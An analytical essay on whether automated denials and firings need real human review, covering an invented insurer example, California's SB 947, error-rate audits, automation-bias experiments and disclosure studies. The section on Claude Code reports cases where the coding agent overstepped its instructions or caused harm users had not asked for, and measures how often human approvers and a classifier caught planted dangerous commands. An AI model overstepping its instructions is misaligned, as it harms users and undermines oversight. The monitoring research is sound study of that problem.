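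But two notorious failures can't show how often this happens. Organisations that replaced approvals with working limits and audits would attract little attention, and nobody seems to have counted them. Keeping the approval click also doesn't cause anyone to build better safeguards, and it may even make them seem unnecessary, as Green argues about human oversight generally. To address the defenders' worry, a regulator could let the insurer end its approvals only after it had put the rate limit, the audits and the named manager in place and shown that they caught at least as many errors as the employee did.

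## The case for requiring real review, and the case for publishing error rates

Two other views reject the choice between disclosing that nobody reviewed a denial and having someone approve it with a click. The first is that the insurer should pay someone to examine a serious denial properly before sending it. The second is that the error rate matters much more than who looked at a denial, and that the insurer should have to measure and publish that rate.

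### Why a notice may not be enough

Supporters of mandatory review object that a notice shifts the work of finding errors from the organisation that made them to the people they harmed. Green makes a similar criticism of rights to human review after the fact. A policyholder whose claim was wrongly denied may read "No person reviewed your claim before we denied it", but still has to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble, collect medical records and wait, even though the insurer chose the software and already has the file.

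The burden probably doesn't fall evenly either. In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and gave 175,000 students estimated grades instead. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq says richer families would probably be better able to appeal a disappointing estimate. He gives no data for this and uses it to argue against individual appeals in general. But it also supports review before the decision, which covers people who would never appeal. In the invented figures used earlier, 160 of the 200 wrongly denied policyholders did not appeal, even after a label had doubled the number of appeals.

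### California's SB 947

California has taken this approach to firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a person to corroborate its output, and may not use the output for the decision if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law also bars employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

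The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill with the Teamsters union, presented the signing as a step towards human control of AI at work. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, had argued that nobody should lose a job to an algorithm (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). Supporters also pointed to a 2025 survey by the careers website ResumeBuilder, in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions with no human input (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026).

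The requirement to corroborate is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may rely on data that the system itself collected or used rather than on other information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles blog, 2026) objects that this lets a person check the system's output against the system's own data. It gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore where software tracked how long each worker's scanner sat idle. A reviewer there could confirm from the log that a scanner was idle for 40 minutes and approve the firing without asking whether the scanner was broken.

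A reviewer can sometimes catch a mistake using only the system's own data, without a second source. The Assembly committee describes cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer would see that mistake by watching the video, but not by reading only the safety score.

The June 2026 draft was stricter. It required an "independent investigation" and also covered contractors, so it would have protected gig drivers whom a platform cuts off. The final version covers only employees. Some lawyers still suggest doing more than the minimum. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to have a trained person review each recommendation and to document the review.

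The employer must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision, stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must also name a contact, mention the right to a description of the data the system used, and state that the employer may not retaliate. This is a review label, but the law only allows it to report that a review took place and supported the output. An employee would receive the same sentence whether the reviewer glanced at a log or spent an afternoon interviewing colleagues. An employer that considers its reliance less than "primary" need not send the notice at all, and the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill, complains that the law never defines the word. In an enforcement case, though, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily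 on the system or that it complied.

California's privacy rules, which start to apply six months earlier, may close part of the gap. According to the Business Software Alliance's summary, a decision has human involvement under these rules only if the reviewer analyses the output together with other relevant information. An employer whose reviewer only rereads the scanner log might satisfy SB 947 but fail this test. The firing would then count as automated under the privacy rules, and the employer would generally owe the worker advance notice and either an opt-out or a human appeal. The trade group considers the overlapping standards a burden, but they give the employee a second chance at a real review if the privacy rules cover the employer.

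Enforcement is modest. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators deleted a provision that would have let workers sue, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer saves $100 by skipping a two-hour review, the penalty alone deters skipping it only when the state catches at least one violation in five. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, so the total deterrent may be larger.

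### The cost, and who would do the reviewing

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, published an estimate that SB 7, the previous year's version of the bill, would cost employers between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year in extra human resources staff. An affiliated foundation commissioned the analysis, which assumed that 2 per cent of workers would ask to see their data. Newsom vetoed SB 7, partly because of what he called "unfocused notification requirements". SB 947 omits SB 7's right to appeal and its requirement of notice before use, so the estimate is a poor guide to what the new law will cost.

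Reviewing firings may take little time. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in a little over a year. Two hours of review for each would have taken 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working time. But automated warnings are probably far more common, and an employer would have to review those too if they count as discipline.

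Reviewing all 10,000 of the insurer's denials would cost much more. If each review took half an hour and a reviewer cost $100 an hour, the insurer would spend $500,000, or $2,500 for each of the 200 errors, even if the reviewers caught every one. That is hard to justify for a $350 blood test like Nick van Terheyden's, but $50 per review is a small expense when the denied claim is for a $50,000 operation.

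Even with enough money, there might not be enough reviewers. The Cigna doctor who denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month would have needed 30,000 hours to spend half an hour on each. That is a month's work for almost 190 full-time doctors, many of whom would be more useful treating patients. Without enough reviewers, the legal duty could produce more nominal approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. The same work considers it impossible for a person to approve each action of a software agent that plans and acts over a long task.

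Supporters can reply that the duty should cover only serious decisions, and that its cost usefully discourages companies from deciding against people. An insurer that has to spend half an hour on every denial has a reason to pay small, doubtful claims instead of disputing them. An employer that can't find a competent reviewer can decline to fire anyone based only on the software's output, as SB 947 already requires when nobody can corroborate it. Some opponents accept part of this. SHRM's *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Talking Points*, from an association of human resources professionals, supports "meaningful human oversight" but calls for limiting the law to high-risk uses and making its standards clearer. The two sides then disagree mostly about which decisions justify the expense.

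### Counting errors instead

Huq distinguishes the complaint that a machine got a person's facts wrong from the complaint that the machine is badly built and makes too many errors, or makes them unfairly. He thinks the law should concentrate on the second, through mandatory audits or an ombudsman, and should give people a right to a "well-calibrated instrument". In an earlier law review article, he found no good general justification for a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) summarises his alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

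Part of Huq's case is that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to increase mistakes, a finding he traces to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954. By Huq's own description, that work compared statistical tools with clinical judgement, which is different from asking a person to check a tool. Michigan's fraud findings are also evidence against the claim, since those that staff had handled were wrong less often than the software's own. Huq replies that the staff's error rate of 44 per cent is not much better than flipping a coin, and that the important question is whether any affordable system could detect fraud accurately. This seems right for Michigan, because better sign-off on each finding would not have fixed a process that was wrong so often.

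Errors can also be profitable. Huq reports that the Michigan agency's revenue from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million under the software. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) starts from this kind of conflict of interest. It treats organisations that make decisions about people as agents of the public, who may use secrecy to serve themselves. It argues that a regulator can demand error rates and outcomes across groups with little downside, because these figures neither expose trade secrets nor help people game the system, two objections companies often raise to disclosure. If the figures look bad, the organisation would have to explain them and might have to disclose more.

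Under such a scheme the insurer might publish:

- the share of its denials that were wrong, from an independent audit, and the share of its payments that were wrong;
- the same figures for different groups of patients and types of claim;
- its *override rate*, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change before they take effect;
- its *reversal rate*, the share of appealed denials that it overturns.

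*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI tools for lawyers, similarly asks for measured failure rates on each task and for the share of output that reviewers accept unchanged. It also asks how the tools' errors differ from typical human errors.

The breakdown matters because an average can hide a concentration of errors. Suppose 500 of the insurer's denials concern one rare disease, and 100 of those are wrong. The error rate is 20 per cent for that disease and about 1 per cent for everything else, but the overall rate is still 2 per cent.

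An audit also needs a large enough sample. About 13 per cent of random samples of 100 denials would contain no errors. A sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimated error rate between 1 and 3 per cent. At half an hour per denial, reviewing that sample would take 500 hours, a tenth of the time needed to review every denial.

The reversal rate is cheaper to collect than the error rate but easier to misread. If 500 policyholders appealed and the insurer overturned 100 denials, its reversal rate would be 20 per cent, ten times its error rate. Another 100 people with good claims would still have received nothing. An insurer could also lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals.

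Someone has to decide what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing the correct outcome, which is often unsettled. Two Cigna doctors rejected van Terheyden's claim before an outside reviewer accepted it, so an audit by Cigna's own staff might have counted that denial as correct. Firing decisions are even harder to judge, because people can agree on what a worker did but disagree about whether it justified dismissal.

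An insurer that only has to publish its error rate still keeps the money it saved through wrong denials. If each of the 200 wrong denials saved it $350 and only 20 people won their appeals, it would keep $63,000 from the other 180. Liability could remove that gain. A regulator might charge the insurer for the number of errors estimated from the audit without identifying every victim, but victims would then receive nothing unless someone found them. Lawsuits could compensate individuals, but Huq prefers regulation because the people who complain give a partial and perhaps distorted picture of the errors. SB 947 instead penalizes an employer for skipping the review or the notice, whether or not the employee deserved to be fired.

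### Why a recipient might still want to know

A policyholder can't tell from a 2 per cent error rate whether their own denial was an error. They may have information that neither the software nor the auditor has, such as that an earlier treatment failed. Knowing whether anyone has considered that information is more useful to them than the error rate.

Review can also change the odds that a denial is wrong. If the insurer gave half of its 10,000 denials a substantive review, and the reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, about 0.4 per cent of the reviewed denials it sent out would be wrong, against 2 per cent of the unreviewed ones. The insurer could truthfully publish an overall error rate of 1.2 per cent, but that figure would describe neither group. If it labelled each denial as reviewed or unreviewed and published a separate rate for each group, policyholders would know which rate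 applied to them.

Some people would want a person to consider their case even if it made no difference to accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the assumption that human decisions are so flawed that machines would improve on them, and argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. An employee might reasonably feel that an employer of ten years owes them a conversation before firing them. This is a reason to require real review for some decisions, because from a label the employee could only learn that the conversation never happened.

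### Where the four answers part

| Answer | What the insurer would do | What a wrongly denied policyholder would gain | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that nobody reviewed the decision | Print the sentence on every letter and remove the signature | A reason to appeal | Few people appeal |
| Keep a light approval step | Have an employee approve each denial in seconds | A small chance that someone stops the denial | The employee catches almost nothing, and the signature misleads people |
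| Require real review | Have a qualified person examine serious denials before posting them | A good chance that someone stops the denial | Reviews shrink to clicks as volume grows |
| Publish error rates | Pay for independent audits and bear the cost of errors | Better software later, and possibly compensation | A good average hides a bad decision |

An insurer might, for instance, review expensive claims properly, label the rest and audit both. How much weight to give each answer depends on five factual questions:

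- How many errors does a quick approval catch? If it stops only one or two wrong denials for every 200 that go out, little remains of the case for keeping it.
- What do people do when they learn that nobody looked? The label helps most if people with good claims appeal more often. It does harm if it mainly upsets people whose denials were correct, or if everyone ignores it.
- Does a label improve *trust calibration*, the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is? Because most of the insurer's denials are correct, a label that made policyholders distrust all of them would worsen the match.
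- Do deployers disclose truthfully? An insurer that calls four seconds a review defeats the label, and one that chooses a friendly auditor defeats the error rate.
- Can an outsider verify that a review took place? *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests monitoring override rates, and treats overrides that seem random as a warning sign, like a complete absence of them. For the highest-stakes decisions it would also have officials write out their reasons instead of only approving or rejecting an output. If such checks don't work, a law that requires real review will mostly produce signatures.

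## How many errors light approval steps catch

The insurer's employee does some good if they catch wrong denials without overturning too many right ones. Experiments suggest this is hard. Even experts miss errors they would probably have avoided working without a machine, and people who approve one request after another get worse as they go.

### Why people stop checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission). The insurer's employee can make only errors of commission, by approving wrong denials, because the employee never sees the claims that the software paid by mistake.

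Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. They could see the image and knew how to read it, so the wrong suggestion seems to have misled them.

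One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They had 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the testimony. About half the participants gave their verdict before seeing the rating, and 66 per cent of them judged the third case correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the rating first.

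Seeing the AI's rating first helped people when the AI was right. Of those who saw it first, 63 per cent judged both of the other cases correctly, against 35 per cent of those who judged on their own. So an insurer whose software gets 98 per cent of denials right may get more accurate answers from an employee who sees the software's answer first. But the employee is there to catch the other 2 per cent, and seeing the software's answer first makes those errors harder to catch.

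Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because someone who approves everything will be right 49 times out of 50. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30 per cent of the cases after the first ten, and the Spanish participants in a third of theirs. Both groups had much more reason to stay alert than the insurer's employee, so the experiments may overstate how well people check decisions at work.

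The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. At many insurers, approving a denial might take one click, while overturning it takes a form and a written reason. Bias also tends to increase as an answer becomes harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

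Research on the effect of time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI support in pathology, suggests that the effect depends on the task. This uncertainty matters little for the insurer's employee, because nobody can read a medical file in four seconds, or in the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna.

### What people catch when they click "approve"

The most direct measurement comes from Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. It writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it used to ask for permission before most commands that could do damage. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent in a later count.

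A high approval rate does not by itself show how many dangerous commands people miss, since most of the commands were harmless. To measure this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

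Anthropic also tested a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89.0 per cent). The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring every command to pass both checks would have raised the share stopped to 89.6 per cent. An employee who approves decisions after a good automated check might therefore add very little, at least if they behave like these testers.

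The 13.6 per cent figure may be too low, because the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. It could also be too high, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to spot than a denial that conflicts with page 40 of a medical file. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because its customers disliked the interruptions.

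The company's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

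In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier, rather than human approval, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the tool had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic conceded that the switch is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. But the company compared the two methods before making the switch. An insurer that wanted to remove an employee's approval step could run the same test by planting wrong denials in the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

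Outside experiments, researchers usually know how often officials override a system but not how many of its errors they miss. In Catalonia, prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending. They disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, even though only about 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend, according to reports that Agudo and colleagues cite. The low rate of disagreement may reflect rubber-stamping, but we cannot tell from the 18 per cent how many ratings the officials should have changed, because a person can be at high risk and not reoffend. The officials may also not know how accurate the program is, since it does not show them.

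People do not accept everything a machine offers them. At a large health system in New York City, 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the insurer's employee has to make an effort to reject a denial, while ignoring a draft takes none. The figure also does not measure how many errors remained in the drafts they used.

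Real editing can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft, nearly 70 times as long as the insurer's employee spends on a denial. A clinician who was at the appointment can also compare the note with what they remember. Even so, clinicians find omissions particularly hard to spot, because they have to notice what is absent. The insurer's employee has the same difficulty if the software ignores a document and leaves it out of the summary.

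### Whether a person improves on good software

Most research on people and AI addresses the broader question of how well they perform together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

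The relevant comparison depends on what the deployer would otherwise do. For a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool, the gain over unaided doctors is encouraging. The insurer already has the software and is deciding whether to add a person, so it needs to know whether the two together do better than the software alone. If the software is better than the employee working alone, the average result suggests they may not.

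*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, found a similar pattern, with a shortfall of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It mostly covered older kinds of AI. Combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues point out that the losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, and the gains in tasks where they created something.

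These averages cover very different experiments, in which people mostly did more than approve or reject an answer. AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting figures, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The averages are a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps, but the insurer can't use them to determine whether its own employee does.

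The experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) comes closer to the insurer's position. In 2021, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. They received estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, and others could change it first.

Participants who could change the estimates did so 63 per cent of the time and made them slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, against 17.4 for people who could not change the estimates. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates with the largest errors but 64 per cent of the rest, and they corrected the large errors by less. This should worry an insurer that hopes its employee will at least stop the worst mistakes, although a denied claim for childbirth is much easier to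 recognise as a mistake than a pupil's unlikely test score.

The participants were not experts, received no feedback and saw only the information that the model had used. Someone with experience or an additional source of information might do better. California's SB 947 lets a reviewer check a system's output against the system's own data. A reviewer who, like these participants, has no other information must interpret the same facts better than the system does to catch its errors.

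The experiment also supports Green's argument that human oversight makes people more willing to accept an algorithm. When participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, they chose the model over an equally accurate person 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, which were less accurate.

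### The insurer's 200 errors

Suppose the insurer's employee catches 30 per cent of the 200 wrong denials, about twice the rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and mistakenly overturns 0.5 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones. The employee then stops 60 wrong denials but approves 49 claims that the insurer should have refused, so the number of errors falls from 200 to 189. The employee has changed 109 of the 10,000 decisions, an override rate of 1.09 per cent.

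The gain is small because right denials outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one. If the employee catches a share *c* of the wrong denials and overturns a share *f* of the right ones, 200(1 − *c*) + 9,800*f* errors remain. The employee reduces the total only if *f* is less than *c* divided by 49. Someone who catches 30 per cent of the wrong denials must therefore overturn fewer than about one in 163 right ones. At the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent, the employee would catch only 27 wrong denials, and if they still overturned 49 right ones, the total would rise from 200 to 222.

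More time should help on both counts. The catch rates below are invented because the experiments show little about how much each extra minute adds.

| Time per denial | Wrong denials caught | Right denials overturned | Errors left | Override rate | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 60 (30%) | 49 (0.5%) | 189 | 1.09% | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 120 (60%) | 29 (0.3%) | 109 | 1.49% | 833 |
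| 30 minutes | 160 (80%) | 10 (0.1%) | 50 | 1.70% | 5,000 |

On these figures, the four-second approval takes the least work per error removed, at about one hour, compared with 9 hours when the employee spends five minutes on each denial and 33 hours when they spend half an hour. That is the best case for a light approval step, and it depends on the employee catching 30 per cent of wrong denials at a speed that leaves no time to open the file. If the rate is closer to the 5 per cent that the testers managed late in their sessions, the employee stops ten wrong denials and the insurer would be better off without the step.

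The total also gives both kinds of error equal weight, though policyholders would consider wrong denials worse. With review, the insurer would pay 60 more valid claims and 49 more invalid ones. Wrong denials would fall from 200 to 140, and the chance that any given denial letter is wrong would fall from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Policyholders would benefit from this, even if they bore part of the cost through higher premiums. Mistakenly overturned decisions would be more harmful if the software were removing violent threats from a website and a moderator restored some of them.

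An override rate of 1.09 per cent looks like rubber-stamping, but very different reviewers could produce it:

| Reviewer who overturns 109 denials | Wrong denials caught | Right denials overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturns a denial only when sure that it is wrong | 109 | 0 | 91 |
| Approves in four seconds, as above | 60 | 49 | 189 |
| Picks denials at random | 2 | 107 | 305 |

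The override rate is more informative if the insurer also knows how often its software is wrong. A reviewer who overturns 109 denials can't have caught more than 109 of the 200 errors, so the insurer must have sent out at least 91 wrong denials. But if the software had made only ten errors, a perfect reviewer would have overturned ten denials in 10,000, or 0.1 per cent, so a low rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking. Reviewers can also override often and badly, as the participants in Zurich did when they changed 63 per cent of the estimates and made them worse.

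### Changes that help reviewers

Reviewers seem to do better when they have fewer and more substantial decisions to make. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of requests to run single commands but 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that people who routinely approve one kind of request can still consider another carefully. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

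In the German study *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The study recorded how they worked and felt, so it can't show which approach caught more errors.

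An insurer could use a second program to choose which denials a person reviews. If it matched the results of Anthropic's classifier in its earlier test, which missed 17 per cent of real problems and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, it would flag 166 of the 200 wrong denials and 39 of the right ones. Reviewing each of these 205 for half an hour would take about 103 hours. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the errors would stop 133 wrong denials, more than in the invented example of five minutes on every file, in an eighth of the time. Medical denials may well be harder to classify than computer commands, and a second program trained on the same data might make the same mistakes as the first.

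Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer has better experimental support, but the benefit can disappear. Of the Spanish participants who judged first, 66 per cent gave the correct answer, but only 43 per cent did so once they had seen the wrong AI rating and could confirm or modify it. That was not significantly better than the 34 per cent among people who saw the rating from the start. Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the wrong rating outright, while another 67 chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the correct one.

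Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 260 people rated the probability of guilt in nine cases from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly indicated guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who saw the rating first. An insurer could keep this benefit by recording the reviewer's first answer and sending any disagreement with the AI to a colleague instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider, but it would have to pay for a full review of each case.

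Explanations of an AI's answer reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check than to work out alone, and can otherwise increase it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations with no AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Written reasons increased their reliance on the AI, and persuasive reasons seemed especially influential.

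Both groups with AI still outperformed the evaluators without it. Following good advice more closely improves the average result even if it makes people worse at catching bad advice. The 2026 meta-analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But a reviewer of denials is there to catch bad advice, and an explanation such as "the policy requires a failed earlier treatment, and none appears in the file" is more useful for that than a fluent paragraph on medical necessity, because the reviewer can search the file for the treatment.

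Training may help as well. In an experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), 9.0 per cent of members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 3.9 per cent of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and those differences could explain some of the gap.

The easiest change might be to the form on the employee's screen. If people correct fewer errors when correction takes more work, the insurer could let the employee overturn a denial with one click, or require a written reason for approving a denial as well as for overturning one.

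## How people respond when told that no human reviewed a decision

If a quick human approval stops few wrong denials, whether the insurer's 200 wrongly denied policyholders get paid depends mostly on what they do after opening the letter. Telling them "No person reviewed your claim before we denied it" helps them only if it leads some of them to appeal and win.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares telling people no human reviewed a decision with sending them a signed letter that an employee approved in seconds. Most researchers have instead tested telling people that AI played some part, and those results don't simply carry over to the absence of review. A few have compared decisions that AI makes alone with decisions in which a person has a role, which comes closer.

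### Learning that AI was involved

The largest effect was in sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), either chatbots or human workers phoned more than 6,200 customers with a highly structured sales pitch. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought the chatbots less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although their abilities had not changed. The effect was weaker if the disclosure came later or the customer had used AI before.

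A sales call is a poor model for a denial letter because people lose nothing by hanging up on a salesperson, but a policyholder who throws the letter away may lose money. The chatbots were also far more primitive than current ones.

Disclosure made much less difference to patients. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. The members read replies to imaginary patients about subjects ranging from a prescription refill to a possible cancer. The researchers varied whether AI or a human wrote each reply and, separately, which of the two they named as its author. On a five-point scale, members were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies written by AI, but naming AI as the author lowered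 satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human. Still, members were satisfied in 78 per cent of ratings when the label named AI, against 82 per cent when it named a human.

Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, measured people's behaviour rather than their feelings. They emailed 4,534 students at an American university about short-term jobs. Employers had picked keywords and software had searched the students' LinkedIn profiles for those keywords, so the emails could truthfully credit either one with the recommendation. Some emails credited an AI matching algorithm, some credited the employer, and some named no source. Crediting AI lowered the share of students who clicked through to the job by 2.3 percentage points, more than a quarter of the 8.2 per cent average. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, which appears to be a later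 account of the same experiment, gives a similar figure.

The insurer could similarly describe the same four-second click as "One of our medical staff approved this decision" or "nobody opened your file", and both could be true. The students' behaviour suggests that the choice of description can change what people do.

In both experiments, naming a human had no detectable effect compared with naming nobody. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human author unless they learn otherwise, and the students seem to have made the same assumption about employers. This supports the factual premise of the honesty argument, but it also makes that argument more demanding, because an insurer that only removed the employee's signature might leave most of the false impression in place. However, neither experiment involved denials, and people may expect more automation from an insurer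 than from their own doctor.

Telling people that a human reviewed an AI's output doesn't seem to prevent the loss of trust that comes with disclosing AI use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Some of the loss of trust is therefore a response to the use of AI itself, and these experiments can't show how much a lack of human review would add to it.

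*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) offers an explanation for why people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. They first see the work as less typical of how such work is done, then doubt the person's commitment to the job, and finally doubt their authenticity. Doubts about typicality should weaken as AI becomes ordinary. Doubts about commitment might last longer in the insurer's case, because a policyholder who learns that nobody opened the file can fairly conclude that the insurer made little effort. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers leave open whether the loss of trust will fade. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that it isn't universal among news readers.

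### When AI decides alone

Hiring offers the closest evidence on absent review, since software often rejects an application before anyone reads it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose, eight times each, which of two imaginary hiring systems they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied randomly in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about it. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system.

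| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human will look again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
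| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

People valued a human role about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues also tested whether people valued an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, as they should if they valued it only for correcting errors. People valued the appeal roughly the same at an error rate of 10 per cent as at 30 per cent, which suggests that they value being able to ask for another look partly for its own sake. Publishing a low error rate would probably not satisfy them.

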